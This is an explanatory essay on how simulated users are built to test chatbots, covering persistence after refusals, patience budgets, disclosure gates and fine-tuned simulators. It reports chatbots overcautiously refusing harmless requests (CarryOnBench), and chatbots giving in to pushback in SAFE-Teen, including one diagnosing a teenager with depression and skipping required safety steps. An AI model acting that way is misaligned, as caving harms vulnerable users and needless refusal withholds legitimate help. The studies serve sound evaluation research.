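| Every value tried so far | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| The latest attempt, plus alternatives outside the goal after a failure | 90.0% | 93.4% |

In one workflow, the simulated user had a list of five car models to request from a taxi service. When the assistant reported only the task and whether it had succeeded, the user gave up on the taxi after three models and moved on to the restaurant booking. When the assistant also repeated the model it had just tried, the same user requested the fourth, which was available. The first transcript alone would make this user seem to give up easily. Of the workflows that failed when the assistant gave only the task and its outcome, 82.8% succeeded when it restated each attempt.

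The user's own requests name each car, but the simulator didn't reliably infer from them how far down the list it had got. A reply that repeats only the latest attempt helps it keep track. Oddly, a reply that lists the whole history helps less, and the study doesn't explain why.

The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to redirections. Here the assistant suggests one or two alternatives that aren't in the user's goal, much as the library's chatbot offers an e-book. This lowered the success rate by only 2.8 points compared with restating the attempt alone. A simulated user that knows what to ask for next apparently isn't easily sidetracked, at least when the assistant refuses because something is fully booked and not because it objects to the request.

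Teja and colleagues address the memory problem with ReUST, a method in which the simulator writes a note, hidden from the assistant, before each message. The note records the current task, how the last request turned out, which options the user has tried, which remain, and what to do next. With these notes, success against the success-or-failure assistant rose from 72.6% to 93.2%. The assistant's wording also made much less difference, with the standard deviation across the five reply styles falling from 12.4 points to 2.0.

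Simpler reminders helped less or lowered success. A free-text summary reached 80.0%, while repeating the full goal at every turn lowered success to 64.2%. The worst version, at 35.0%, listed tried and untried options but left out whether the last attempt had worked. In about half of its runs, the simulated user booked a taxi and then kept asking for the other cars. This excessive persistence comes from the same kind of failure to keep track of progress as giving up too soon.

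The notes also work only with a capable model. They raised success from 84.6% to 97.4% for the largest model tested (671 billion parameters) but lowered it from 25.2% to 16.8% for the smallest (32 billion).

A developer whose simulated user gives up too soon should therefore test its memory before instructing it to persist. A quick way to do this is to rerun the conversations with an assistant that restates every attempt. If the simulated user then gives up far less often, a stronger instruction to persist would address the wrong problem and may also make the simulated user exaggeratedly hostile.

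Even perfect history tracking isn't enough to make a simulated user realistic, though. Teja and colleagues point out that real users backtrack, while their score rewards strictly following a fixed order. A person might well lose interest after being told for the third time that no taxi is available. History tracking keeps the simulated user from abandoning its goal by accident, but the developer still has to decide how often it should give up deliberately.

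*Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* uses a second model to update the status of each part of the goal after every exchange. The simulator reads the updated list before it writes again. The list can mark a task as attempted but blocked, which distinguishes a task the assistant won't do from one the simulator hasn't requested yet. Without any training, this method improved average scores in 11 of 15 combinations of model and test, by at most 5.4 points. One combination got worse by 9.1 points. Contrary to Teja and colleagues' result, reminding the simulator of only the goal also helped, though usually less than the full status list. The two studies used different models and tasks, and repeating the goal may be more distracting when it is very long, as in Teja and colleagues' study.

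### Building a difficult customer from rules

Some rules apply only after a certain event in the conversation. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built a simulated customer that can be difficult in four ways: asking for services the assistant cannot provide, making small talk and complaining when the assistant ignores it, losing patience, or sending very short, incomplete messages. These categories come from marketing research and real chat logs.

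Impatience is the behaviour closest to escalation after a refusal. The customer can have an outburst when the assistant admits that it has failed or cannot do something, or when the task still isn't done after the customer has supplied everything needed. The chance of an outburst rises with each of these triggers. When one comes, the program picks at random between insults, threats (of legal action or bad publicity, for example) and demands to hurry up. The customer then stays cynical until the end of the conversation. This is an improvement on a customer who arrives furious, because the assistant's actions cause the anger. But under this rule the assistant cannot calm the customer down, even by solving the problem.

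A difficult simulated customer can make a test unfair if it never supplies the details the assistant needs. To prevent this, Shim and colleagues split the customer's goal into pieces of information and track which ones it has mentioned. If the customer tries to leave before mentioning them all, another model adds the missing ones to its message. A separate check deletes the stop marker when the assistant still has to carry out an action or ask for confirmation. The program reruns any conversation that still ends with a detail missing. As a result, the customer can be abusive but can't leave in anger before stating everything it wants. This is sensible for measuring the assistant's competence, but it rules out one of the most natural reactions to bad service.

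The researchers tested five assistants on τ-bench and on booking tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of travel dialogues. Small talk reduced success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative customers. Requests for unavailable services reduced it by about 12% and impatience by about 11%. The effect of impatience varied widely between assistants. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on MultiWOZ fell only from 92.7% to 90.7%, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 62.6% to 47.5%. All five assistants apologised far more to impatient customers. Each conversation allowed only 30 steps, so apologies left fewer steps for the task and delayed the customer further, which could make them angrier. These models are now old, and the effects may differ in size for current ones.

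The requests for unavailable services barely test persistence. The customer gets three extra wishes, such as a particular view from a hotel room, with instructions to include them "if the agent is able to fulfill them", so the customer can drop them once the assistant declines.

Shim and colleagues also tried describing the behaviours in the prompt, without the extra models, but this made the simulated customers easier to serve. With customers who were impatient and prone to unfinished messages, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 92.4% of MultiWOZ tasks when the prompt alone produced the behaviour, and on 80.1% when the event rules controlled it. Nine annotators compared conversations from the two methods for realism and preferred the rule-based customer about 70% of the time overall, and 83% of the time for impatience. They compared only simulations, so their preferences are weak evidence of how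 often or how badly real customers lose their temper.

### Scripting the turn after a refusal

A developer can also fix in advance what kind of message the simulated user sends next. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) does this for users with harmless aims whose requests sound harmful. Its test, CarryOnBench, starts from 398 such requests, each paired with a harmless purpose based on contexts that human annotators had judged safe.

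After the assistant's first answer, the simulated user makes a series of moves from a list of seven:

| Group | Moves |
|---|---|
| Clarifying | Explain the purpose; ask again with the purpose made clear; turn to a related question |
| Challenging | Push back; reword the request without adding anything |
| No content | Stall for time; acknowledge the answer |

The program combines these into sequences under a few constraints. For instance, the last move must have content, and two empty moves may not follow each other. A language model then words each move to fit the conversation so far. This yields 5,970 conversations averaging four assistant replies each.

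To score the 14 assistants, Zheng and colleagues listed the harmless information the user needed for each request, about 18 items on average. First replies covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the items, depending on the assistant. By the end of conversations with at least one clarifying move, coverage was between 37.0% and 75.2%, compared with 15.3% to 49.6% in conversations of the same lengths without any clarification. Clarifying therefore helped much more than simply continuing to talk, which raised coverage only a little.

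The ranking of assistants also changed. GPT-OSS-120b gave the fewest useful first replies (10.5%) but reached 52.5% with clarification. A test that stopped after one message would have made it look overcautious and missed that it often reconsidered after clarification.

Clarification led to more harmful replies. A judge model rated the most harmful reply in each conversation from 1 to 5, and this rating was 0.6 to 2.4 points higher than the first reply's with clarification, compared with 0.2 to 1.8 points without it. Some increase is inevitable, because the worst of several replies can't be less harmful than the first. Thirteen of the 14 assistants gave more of the needed information over a clarified conversation than in a single reply to a request that stated the purpose at once. That comparison is also skewed, because the conversation gave them several replies in which to cover the checklist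 instead of one.

Replies to challenges covered 7.1 points less of the checklist than the assistant's average reply and were no less harmful. Zheng and colleagues conclude that assistants penalise frustrated users. They may be right, but the measure counts information, and a user who only complains hasn't asked for any. Replies to empty acknowledgements such as "I see, okay" scored even lower, at 16.1 points below average, and a brief answer to one of those is hardly a penalty.

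Because the script fixes the sequence of moves before the conversation starts, a simulated user may unrealistically push back against an assistant that has just been helpful. Annotators still rated 82.1% of the user's messages natural by majority vote, but this is weak evidence of realism. Their agreement was barely above chance, and individual annotators rated anywhere from 12% to 100% of messages natural. A message can also sound natural on its own even if few people would send it at that point in the conversation.

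### Comparing different reactions to the same limit

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids badly timed moves by having the simulated user wait for the assistant to act first. It tests how chatbots treat simulated teenagers aged 13 to 17 who bring up mental health, medical questions or their attachment to the chatbot. Twelve clinicians wrote 106 scenarios and chose which of the teenager's reactions to vary in each, producing 983 versions.

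A conversation runs normally until the chatbot refuses something or sets a safety limit. The program then copies the conversation and continues each copy with a different reaction, in which the simulated teenager accepts the limit, asks again in a different way, or uses emotional pressure to keep asking. The copies are identical before the split, so later differences come from the teenager's reaction or from randomness in the two models. The same method compares teenagers who accept an offer of outside help with those who decline it. The researchers scored 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, half of them with an added prompt that identified the user as a teenager and gave instructions for keeping them safe.

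Pushing back led to more failures in several areas:

| Safety limit | Increase in failures, no added prompt | With the teen-safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Help with substance misuse | 11.9 points | 4.0 points |
| Mental health diagnosis | 11.8 points | 9.9 points |
| Personal medication advice | 9.7 points | 7.7 points |
| Medical diagnosis | 7.3 points | 4.5 points |

The prompt reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but did much less to stop chatbots from giving in to requests for a diagnosis. In one conversation, a chatbot with the prompt declined to diagnose a teenager, who accepted its answer. In the paired conversation, the same teenager kept asking, and by the seventh message the chatbot had told them they had depression.

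The teenager's refusal of outside help raised failures on emotional dependence (encouraging the teenager to rely on the chatbot, or doing nothing to reduce that reliance) by 17.6 points without the prompt, but by only 1.6 points with it. Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning text that nine chatbots save before replying. When a chatbot had noticed a risk but decided to skip a step that the safety criteria required, it almost always gave the teenager's refusal as the reason. This supports Nepal and colleagues' case for testing past the first referral.

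Pushback gets the user less information in CarryOnBench but more forbidden answers in SAFE-Teen. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measure different things. CarryOnBench scores the replies to individual challenges, while SAFE-Teen follows a teenager who may keep up the pressure for many exchanges and records the worst outcome. An assistant could easily hold firm after one complaint and give in after several.

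SAFE-Teen's realism checks are better suited to their purpose than CarryOnBench's, but they are small. Four clinicians, who did not know which model had played the teenager, rated the chosen simulator "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. No teenagers checked the messages. The scoring is also less certain than readers might assume from the number of conversations. The judge model matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 cases where both the judge and the clinicians rated the chatbot's handling, agreement was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

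### The designer decides how persistent the user is

Prompts and rules give a developer a lot of control cheaply. SAFE-Teen's designers can isolate the effect of one reaction because they can trigger it whenever they like, which nobody could do with real teenagers in distress. The added cost is mostly extra language model calls for tracking and checking.

Because researchers control how the simulated users behave, none of these studies measures how often people persist. In CarryOnBench, the researchers sampled conversations so that two thirds contain a clarification. A formula makes Shim and colleagues' customers angrier with each failure. Such choices can change results substantially. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients who followed a fixed plan first got a chatbot to overstep its role after 9.21 turns on average, compared with 4.64 turns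 for patients who adapted to each reply.

The effect of pushback on the average failure rate depends on how many real teenagers push back, which can only be learned by observing them. In SAFE-Teen, pushback raises failures on mental health diagnosis by 11.8 points without the added prompt. As a rough estimate, if one real teenager in five pushed back and the rest accepted the limit, the average failure rate would be about 2.4 points higher than if everyone accepted it. If four in five pushed back, it would be about 9.4 points higher. Mock and colleagues report results for each reaction separately, so someone who later measures the share of teenagers who push back can use it to estimate the average failure rate. They couldn't do this with a single score averaged over the designer's own mix of users.

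## Deciding when a simulated user gives up

A refusal budget is a number that determines when a simulated user gives up. The testing program subtracts from it after each disappointing response, and the user stops trying when it reaches zero. Because the program keeps the count, the language model playing the user can't lose track of it.

### The patience parameter in conversational search

The idea of a simulated user who gives up comes from research on conversational search systems, which may ask what a query means before answering it. In 2021 Salle and colleagues gave their simulator, CoSearcher, two settings, which Balog and Zhai describe in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023). Cooperativeness, between 0 and 1, sets how informative the user's answers are when the system guesses wrong. Patience is the maximum number of turns the user will take.

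Owoicho, Sekulić and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Simulated User Feedback for Conversational Search*, adopted the patience setting for a simulator called ConvSim. Patience is a whole number *p*, and the rule is short:

1. If the system has met the user's information need, stop.
2. Otherwise, give feedback and subtract 1 from *p*.
3. If *p* is 0, stop. If not, continue.

Every turn of feedback counts the same here, however helpful or useless the system has been. *Simulating and Modeling the Risk of Conversational Search* (2022) instead uses two limits, one on all the questions the system asks and one on bad questions. Reaching either limit ends the conversation, but a single irrelevant question may not. The limit on bad questions is closer to a refusal budget, since it counts only what annoys the user.

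### Charging by type of event

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, replace the count of turns with a price list. Their test, Drift-Bench++, measures whether agents can work out what users want when the request is incomplete or mistaken and the goal may change along the way. The starting budget is 10 times a persona's multiplier, which runs from 0.7 for a "spontaneous" user to 1.2 for a "dependent" one. After each action by the agent, the program subtracts a cost:

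| What the agent does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Asks the user a question | 2 |
| Proposes a solution that the user rejects | 4 |
| Sends a message in an unusable format | 1 |
| Uses a tool without involving the user | 0 |

A patience budget of 10 covers five questions, or two rejected proposals and one question. If the agent tries to ask a question that would exceed the remaining budget, it gets no answer and must submit its best solution, which the program then judges. This simulated user therefore never leaves without a final decision.

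Falling patience can also change what the user wants. When the patience budget drops to a preset fraction of its starting value (66% and 33% for the dependent persona), the user changes goal with a probability of 0.6, without announcing it. Most changes add, drop or replace a requirement, but switching to another task entirely has a weight of 20% and counts as abandonment.

Agents did better when they used some of the patience budget. On an online-shopping test, an agent that never asked questions scored 52.5% and finished with 4.5 units left, while the best agent scored 58.0% and finished with 2.4. On retail customer service, the corresponding scores were 49.9% and 71.6%.

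The list of penalties has no entry for refusals, because the test is about agents that misunderstand requests rather than decline them. Adding an entry is easier than deciding how large its penalty should be.

### An illustration: a budget of 5

In this invented example, the library patron who wants to renew a novel starts with 5 points, loses 2 for a bare refusal and 1 for an explained one, and leaves when none are left.

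| Attempt | The patron | The chatbot | Cost | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks to renew the book | Declines without a reason | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Mentions the sixty pages left | Explains that someone has reserved it | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Says the reservation must be a mistake | Declines without a reason | 2 | 0 |

The patron leaves after the third refusal. If the chatbot had explained itself every time, the patron would have stayed for five.

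If simulated users give up sooner after unexplained refusals, a chatbot that explains its refusals can look less safe only because users keep trying for longer. Suppose two chatbots each give in on 5% of attempts, but only one explains its refusals. If the simulated user makes five attempts with that chatbot and three with the other, the first gives in at least once in 23% of conversations and the second in 14%. A developer who makes the simulated user's patience depend on the type of refusal should therefore report failures per attempt as well as per conversation.

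### Fixed and random budgets

With a fixed budget and the same treatment, every user leaves at the same point. Persona multipliers spread the exits over a few values, but each persona still leaves at the same point every time. A chatbot that refuses five times and complies on the sixth attempt would pass every conversation with the patron above. An assistant trained against such users could learn that it only has to stall for five turns.

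Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, draw patience at random. They train an assistant to ask useful questions before it writes the description for an image generator. An impatient simulated user answers *p* questions and then demands the result, where

Pr(p ≤ b) = (b/B)^α, for b = 1, 2, …, B.

Here *B* is the maximum number of questions the assistant may ask, and α controls the shape of the distribution. At α = 1, every stopping point is equally likely. The researchers chose α = 1.5, which makes late exits more common than early ones.

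The same formula can set a refusal budget if *p* counts refusals. The table compares that budget with a fixed budget of 5 and with a constant continuation rate *q*, the rule behind the formula for *P* in the introduction. A constant *q* also produces a random budget, because chance decides after each refusal whether the user continues. I set *q* to 0.71 so that its average budget matches that of the random draw, about 3.5 refusals.

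| User leaves after refusal | Fixed budget | Random draw, B = 5, α = 1.5 | Constant q = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 9% | 29% |
| 2 | 0% | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | 0% | 21% | 15% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 28% | 7% |
| Later | 0% | 0% | 18% |

Under the random draw, the continuation rate falls from 91% after the first refusal to 53% after the fourth and zero after the fifth. A chatbot that gives way on 5% of attempts would fail in about 16% of conversations under the random draw and 15% under the constant rate. But a chatbot that refuses five times and always gives way on the sixth attempt would fail in 18% of conversations under the constant rate and in none under the random draw. A developer can therefore match the average number of attempts and still miss failures that appear only after many attempts.

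Random patience also adds noise, since an assistant may score badly just because it met an impatient user. Pranav M R and colleagues deal with this in training by giving the simulated user the same randomly drawn patience in all 32 attempts at the same task. Someone comparing two assistants could likewise test both with the same patience on each task.

### Leaving the exit to the language model

Some designs have no budget and let the model playing the user decide when to stop. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) prompts a basic simulator to end the conversation when its goal is met, when frustration peaks, or when it has nothing left to ask. Liu and colleagues compare seven simulators with real conversations and have some models decide before each later message whether to stop.

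An agreeable model seldom gets frustrated. *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical triage chatbots, let simulated patients leave before the limit of ten turns, and those who did were mostly satisfied and had no further questions. As Chen points out, τ-bench instructs its simulated user to produce the stop marker only when its goal is satisfied. Early exits in such tests usually indicate success, so counting them as abandonment would record successes as failures.

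### Users who withdraw instead of leaving

A budget only goes down, so it can't represent a person who is put off and later opens up again, or one who keeps talking but stops sharing anything important. A *disclosure gate* represents both with a rule that makes what the simulated user reveals depend on how the assistant behaves.

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionBench*, use one to test 28 chatbots as emotional companions. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, set out the rules of the same simulator in full. Each persona has a list of things it might say, sorted by depth, and the simulator's current level determines how deep it may go:

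| Level | State | What the user may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opening | Surface facts |
| 1 | Asked, or the topic came up naturally | Surface facts, with some testing of the water |
| 2 | Felt heard | Feelings |
| 3 | Felt safe | Feelings |
| 4 | Deep trust | Deepest fears |

Permission is not an obligation, and some items may never come out at all. The assistant can't see the level. After each of its replies, the level changes as follows:

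| What the assistant does | New level |
|---|---|
| Accurately names the feeling the user has just described | At least 2 |
| Goes on listening steadily, without an agenda | At least 3, if already at 2 or above |
| Stays steady through a deep disclosure | 4, if already at 3 or above |
| Keeps up existing warmth, or rushes to give advice | Unchanged |
| Replies blandly | No higher than 1 |
| Judges, lectures or touches a sore point | One lower |

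In an example from *CompanionBench*, a woman writes that she is getting married next year and is terrified. If the chatbot suggests that marriage might feel like giving up her say, she opens up about losing control of her life. If it tells her that such fears are normal and the couple will be very happy, she replies "mm." The reassurance sounds the warmest, but this persona is especially sensitive to being told that she is overthinking.

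A user loses a level after one bad reply, but regaining it has conditions. For example, a single lecture moves a user from "felt safe" to "felt heard", and moving back takes at least two supportive exchanges in a row. The simulator also puts a "guard" over whatever the user was about to say, so the user jokes about it, plays it down or changes the subject. The user may keep doing this after the level has recovered.

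One bland reply drops the user from level 4 to level 1, while a lecture drops them only to level 3. Liu, He and colleagues defend this at the upper levels, arguing that perfunctory replies shouldn't keep someone at their most open. But at level 1 a bland reply has no effect, while a lecture still lowers the user by one level. They call this difference a defect. The rules have no category for refusals. A curt refusal would probably count as bland and a moralising one as a lecture, so at the top level the curt refusal would lower the user's level more.

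This models a kind of giving up that counting messages would not detect. Every conversation in *CompanionBench* lasts 20 turns, so the user never leaves, but may stop confiding by the fifth turn. The gate also allows the assistant to repair the damage, whereas the impatient customers simulated by Shim and colleagues stay cynical whatever the assistant does next.

### What happens without the gate

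The researchers test whether the simulator responds to how it is treated by running each persona with a supportive chatbot and with one that touches its sore points. They then compare how deeply the user opens up (0 for surface, 1 for feelings, 2 for deepest fears). In Chinese, the average difference between the two chatbots was 0.20 for the untrained model and 0.66 for the trained one.

Liu, He and colleagues then deleted from the training examples the labels showing which gate each item was behind and the explanations of the gates and guards. They kept the personal material, the sore points and the general instructions about opening up gradually. They trained a simulator on the edited examples and had it play 100 personas in conversations with 12 chatbots.

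The scores of individual chatbots didn't detectably change, but their ranking did. At both model sizes, at least one chatbot moved three places, compared with one place when the researchers reran the original simulator with a different random seed. At the larger size, the stripped simulator still opened up and withdrew about as much as the intact one, apparently because it had learned the pattern from the example conversations. Checking only the simulator's own behaviour there would not have revealed the change in ranking.

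The comparison with the rerun is weaker than it looks. The rerun used the same trained model, so it shows how much the ranking varies between sets of conversations. The stripped simulator came from a separate training run, and two runs on identical data might also produce different rankings. A smaller simulator trained with the gate information intact produced a ranking that correlated less closely with the original (0.85, against 0.99 for the larger simulator), so the ranking is sensitive to other changes too. The researchers say that a shift in either direction doesn't show that removing the gate does harm.

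Replacing the trained simulator with a prompted GPT-5.1 had the opposite effect. Every chatbot's score rose by about half a point, but none moved more than two places in the ranking. Someone who checked only the ranking would conclude that the two simulators were interchangeable, and would then mistake the higher scores for progress.

### Where the numbers come from

None of these designs bases its patience settings on observations of users who had been refused. Zhang and colleagues describe their personas as conditions for a stress test, not estimates of how common such users are. They compared their categories of misunderstanding and goal change with 16,596 real sessions, but that doesn't justify reducing patience by 4 when a proposal is rejected. Pranav M R and colleagues call their choice of α heuristic.

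Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, mix the two approaches. They take the probabilities of the user's next action from five collections of dialogues, but set patience by hand at extreme values, −0.9 for an impatient user and 0.9 for a patient one. In their model, patience affects whether a finished dialogue counts as a success, not when the conversation ends. It enters through the term *p*/*l*, where *p* is patience and *l* is the dialogue's length. For the impatient user, this term is −0.9 in a dialogue of length 1 and −0.045 in one of length 20, so the penalty shrinks as the dialogue gets longer, when impatience should make it grow. Bernard and Balog acknowledge that the formula's weights are somewhat arbitrary.

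The disclosure gate comes mainly from psychological theory, which holds that people reveal themselves gradually as a relationship deepens. Real conversations supplied material for the personas and part of the training data, but did not teach the simulator to open up and close off. Liu, He and colleagues measured this with a simpler version of their comparison between good and bad treatment, which counts only whether the user gets past surface facts. The difference was 0.61 for a simulator trained on synthetic conversations alone and 0.08 for one trained on real conversations alone. One reason is that raters judged the chatbot a good companion in just 2.28% of the real conversations.

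Tests against real people only partly support the gate. In 999 sessions, deep material tended to appear after a gate had opened, as the theory predicts. But once separate model calls labelled the two sides of the conversation, how often the chatbot earned a new level did not reliably predict how deep the person eventually went. Two models labelling the chatbot's behaviour also agreed on only 51% of turns, so the levels are uncertain.

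The user study by Pranav M R and colleagues comes closest to measuring patience. In 456 rounds, 76 participants tried to recreate a picture and could answer up to 15 questions from the assistant. They answered a median of three, and the middle half of rounds had between one and five answers. With *B* = 15, the researchers' formula would predict an average of 9.5 answers, with only 9% of users stopping by the third. This suggests that the formula makes too many users stop late, though it isn't a strict test because the researchers used different limits in training. A constant chance of stopping, about one in five before each question, fits the summary figures much better.

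Participants also answered fewer questions from the trained assistant (2.8 on average) than from the untrained one (4.9), although the trained assistant's questions helped them get better results. Perhaps they stopped once they had conveyed enough, as the researchers suggest, but the trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer, which may have tired people sooner. Conversations with the trained assistant took fewer turns and less time but contained more words, so whether these users look more or less patient depends on whether the budget is counted in words or turns.

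### How to estimate a budget from logs

A researcher with enough refusals could replace the invented numbers by treating each refusal as a point where the user either tries again or gives up. Let *q*₁ be the share who try again after a first refusal, *q*₂ the share who try again after a second, and so on. The share still trying after *n* refusals is then

S(n) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

Each rate should include only people who received that refusal. Suppose a chatbot refuses 1,000 people and 400 try again, so *q*₁ is 0.4. It answers 100 of them and refuses the other 300, of whom 150 try once more, so *q*₂ is 0.5. The estimate of *S*(2) is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Dividing 150 by the original 1,000 gives 15%, which is too low because it counts the 100 people who got an answer as having given up. The program could then draw budgets so that 60% of simulated users leave after one refusal, 20% leave after two,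 and 20% keep trying after that.

The method assumes that the people who got an answer would otherwise have been as persistent as those refused again. That may be false, since a determined user may also give better reasons and so be more likely to get an answer. The least persistent users have also left, so the rise from 0.4 to 0.5 doesn't show that refusal makes people more stubborn. As with any estimate of real users' retries, the researcher has to follow people into new conversations.

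Deciding how much patience each kind of refusal uses up requires a further step. The researcher could model the odds of leaving as a function of how many bare and explained refusals the user has received, then use the ratio of the two effects as the ratio of patience lost. Only ratios matter, because a simulated user who starts with 10 points of patience and loses 4 or 2 per refusal leaves at the same moments as one who starts with 5 and loses 2 or 1. Ordinary logs could mislead, since assistants probably explain some kinds of refusal more than others. Randomly varying the explanation, as Nahar and colleagues did, would solve that problem if participants could also reply.

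Later refusals require even more data than first ones. In the example above, only 30% of refused users receive a second refusal, so estimating *q*₂ as precisely as *q*₁ takes more than three times as many refused users.

Even if the curve is accurate, drawing every user's patience from it could reproduce how many people leave but still make the wrong ones leave early, much as Chen's prompt made both buyers and non-buyers cooler. To avoid that, each user's budget would also have to depend on what they want, how much they want it, and how the assistant has treated them.

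## Fine-tuning simulators on real users' messages

A fine-tuned simulator learns how refused users behave from logged conversations, whereas a developer who writes a persona or sets a refusal budget has to decide that behavior in advance. The simulator can therefore learn realistic persistence only if the logs contain enough examples of it.

### How "flipping the dialogue" works

To train a model on the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's, Naous and colleagues prepare the logs as follows:

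1. GPT-4o reads a logged conversation and writes a short, general summary of what the user wanted.
2. A program cuts the conversation just before each user message. Each cut produces one training example. The input is the summary plus the conversation so far, and the target is the message the person actually sent.
3. The program adds one example containing the whole conversation. Its target is a special marker meaning that the user has left.
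4. The model trains on all these examples.

A conversation with *K* user messages therefore gives *K* + 1 examples. If the library patron from the introduction were a real person in a log, the summary might be "renew a library book". The conversation would produce five examples: the request, the three messages after refusals, and the exit.

Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | summary, conversation so far, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

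where x₁ to x_N are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the target. The exponential of the loss is the *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Lower perplexity means that real users' messages surprise the model less.

The training data also includes users who give up. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants to turn a website into a PDF. The assistant explains how, the user asks it to do the conversion itself, and the assistant apologises that it is only a text-based AI. The simulator is then trained to output the marker that ends the conversation. With enough examples like this, a simulator could learn how often people leave after a refusal without anyone setting the rate by hand.

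### UserLM-8b and its six tests

Naous and colleagues started with 478,498 English conversations from WildChat and removed near-duplicates, including a template that appeared in as many as 81,196 conversations. They kept each user's conversations in a single split so that the model would be tested on users it hadn't seen in training. The training split had 343,951 conversations and 1,047,930 examples. That is about two user messages per conversation, so long disputes with an assistant must be uncommon in the training data.

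They used these examples to train Llama3-8b-Base, a *base model*, which has been trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. The resulting model, UserLM-8b, had a perplexity of 4.3 on unseen WildChat conversations. The assistant version of the same Llama model scored 21.4, and USP-8b, an earlier trained simulator, scored 21.8.

Naous and colleagues then ran six tests of behaviour (all scores are percentages):

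| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | USP-8b | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 74.4 | 66.1 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the goal (lower is better) | 7.7 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending where the real user ended (F1) | 1.4 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 63.5 | – |
| Naturalness | 3.3 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9 | 80.2 | 98.1 | 94.0 | – |
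| Staying on the goal | 71.0 | 88.7 | 97.6 | 94.7 | – |

The F1 score in the third row combines the share of the simulator's exits that were correct with the share of real exits it predicted. Prompted simulators almost never left the conversation, a serious flaw in a study of persistence because failure to leave can be mistaken for persistence.

A commercial detector of AI-written text measured naturalness by estimating how likely each message was to be human-written. Trained simulators averaged between 77% and 81%. Prompted simulators averaged between 0% and 3%, even though their prompt asked for lazy typing and the occasional typo. The scores cover only opening messages, so they don't show whether the simulators react naturally to a refusal.

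The test of whether a simulator stays in the user's role begins with a multiple-choice question from the user. The assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A simulator fails if it answers its own question. Prompted assistant models did so in roughly 20% to 60% of conversations, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

### Resisting a change of subject

Of the six tests, the one for staying on the goal is the closest to a redirection. The user's first message is one of 2,000 factual questions, such as who sang a particular song. GPT-4o, writing as the assistant, says it isn't sure of the answer and offers something else, such as a look at unusual instruments. The simulator then writes the user's next message. GPT-4o judges whether that message repeats or rephrases the question, which counts as staying on the goal, or takes up the suggestion.

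UserLM-8b stayed on the goal 94.7% of the time, compared with 71.0% for GPT-4o. That gap could matter a great deal in a safety test. If the same rates held after every refusal, an assistant that gives way on 5% of attempts would, by the introduction's formula, fail in 15% of conversations with GPT-4o as the simulated user and 50% with UserLM-8b.

The 94.7% score is a poor measure of continuation rate, though. The simulator faces only one redirection, so the score doesn't show what it would do after a third. The assistant says it doesn't know the answer and doesn't object to the question, so the user has no reason to feel accused. The judge has only two labels, neither of which fits a user who leaves or asks about something else. Naous and colleagues also report no score for real people. They treat higher scores as better, but if a quarter of real users would be happy to hear about the unusual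 instruments, UserLM-8b is too stubborn.

Another comparison in the same study suggests a trade-off between staying on goal and sounding natural. When Naous and colleagues trained a simulator from the assistant version of Llama instead of the base model, it stayed on its goal more often (97.8%), but its naturalness score was 56.5%, compared with 80.2% for the simulator trained from the base model. A developer who selected only for resistance to redirection would have picked the less natural simulator.

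### Why GPT-4o solved fewer tasks

Naous and colleagues also used the simulator to test GPT-4o as an assistant, with ten conversations on each of 65 tasks. The tasks were maths word problems and short Python programs. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of them when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers interpret the lower figure as a more realistic estimate, because real users are also vague and inconsistent.

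That may be partly true, but the results for each type of task point to another cause:

| | Maths, GPT-4o as user | Maths, UserLM-8b as user | Python, GPT-4o as user | Python, UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task information the user revealed | 97.1% | 76.5% | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Tasks solved | 85% | 46% | 70% | 63% |

In the maths problems, every piece of information was necessary for the answer. UserLM-8b left out nearly a quarter of it, and the assistant's success rate fell by 39 points. In the programming tasks, the two simulators revealed about the same amount, and the success rate fell by only 7 points. Much of the overall drop may therefore come from problems that no assistant could have solved with the information the simulated user gave.

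The researchers also had to restrict the model's output by blocking the marker it uses to end a conversation, discarding messages longer than 25 words or shorter than three, rejecting exact repetitions, and barring a few common opening words. These restrictions are reasonable for a small model, but because UserLM-8b couldn't end the conversation, the experiment can't show when it would have given up. In the model's documentation, Microsoft recommends that other researchers adopt and adapt the same restrictions, and warns that the model can drift from its role or goal and invent requirements.

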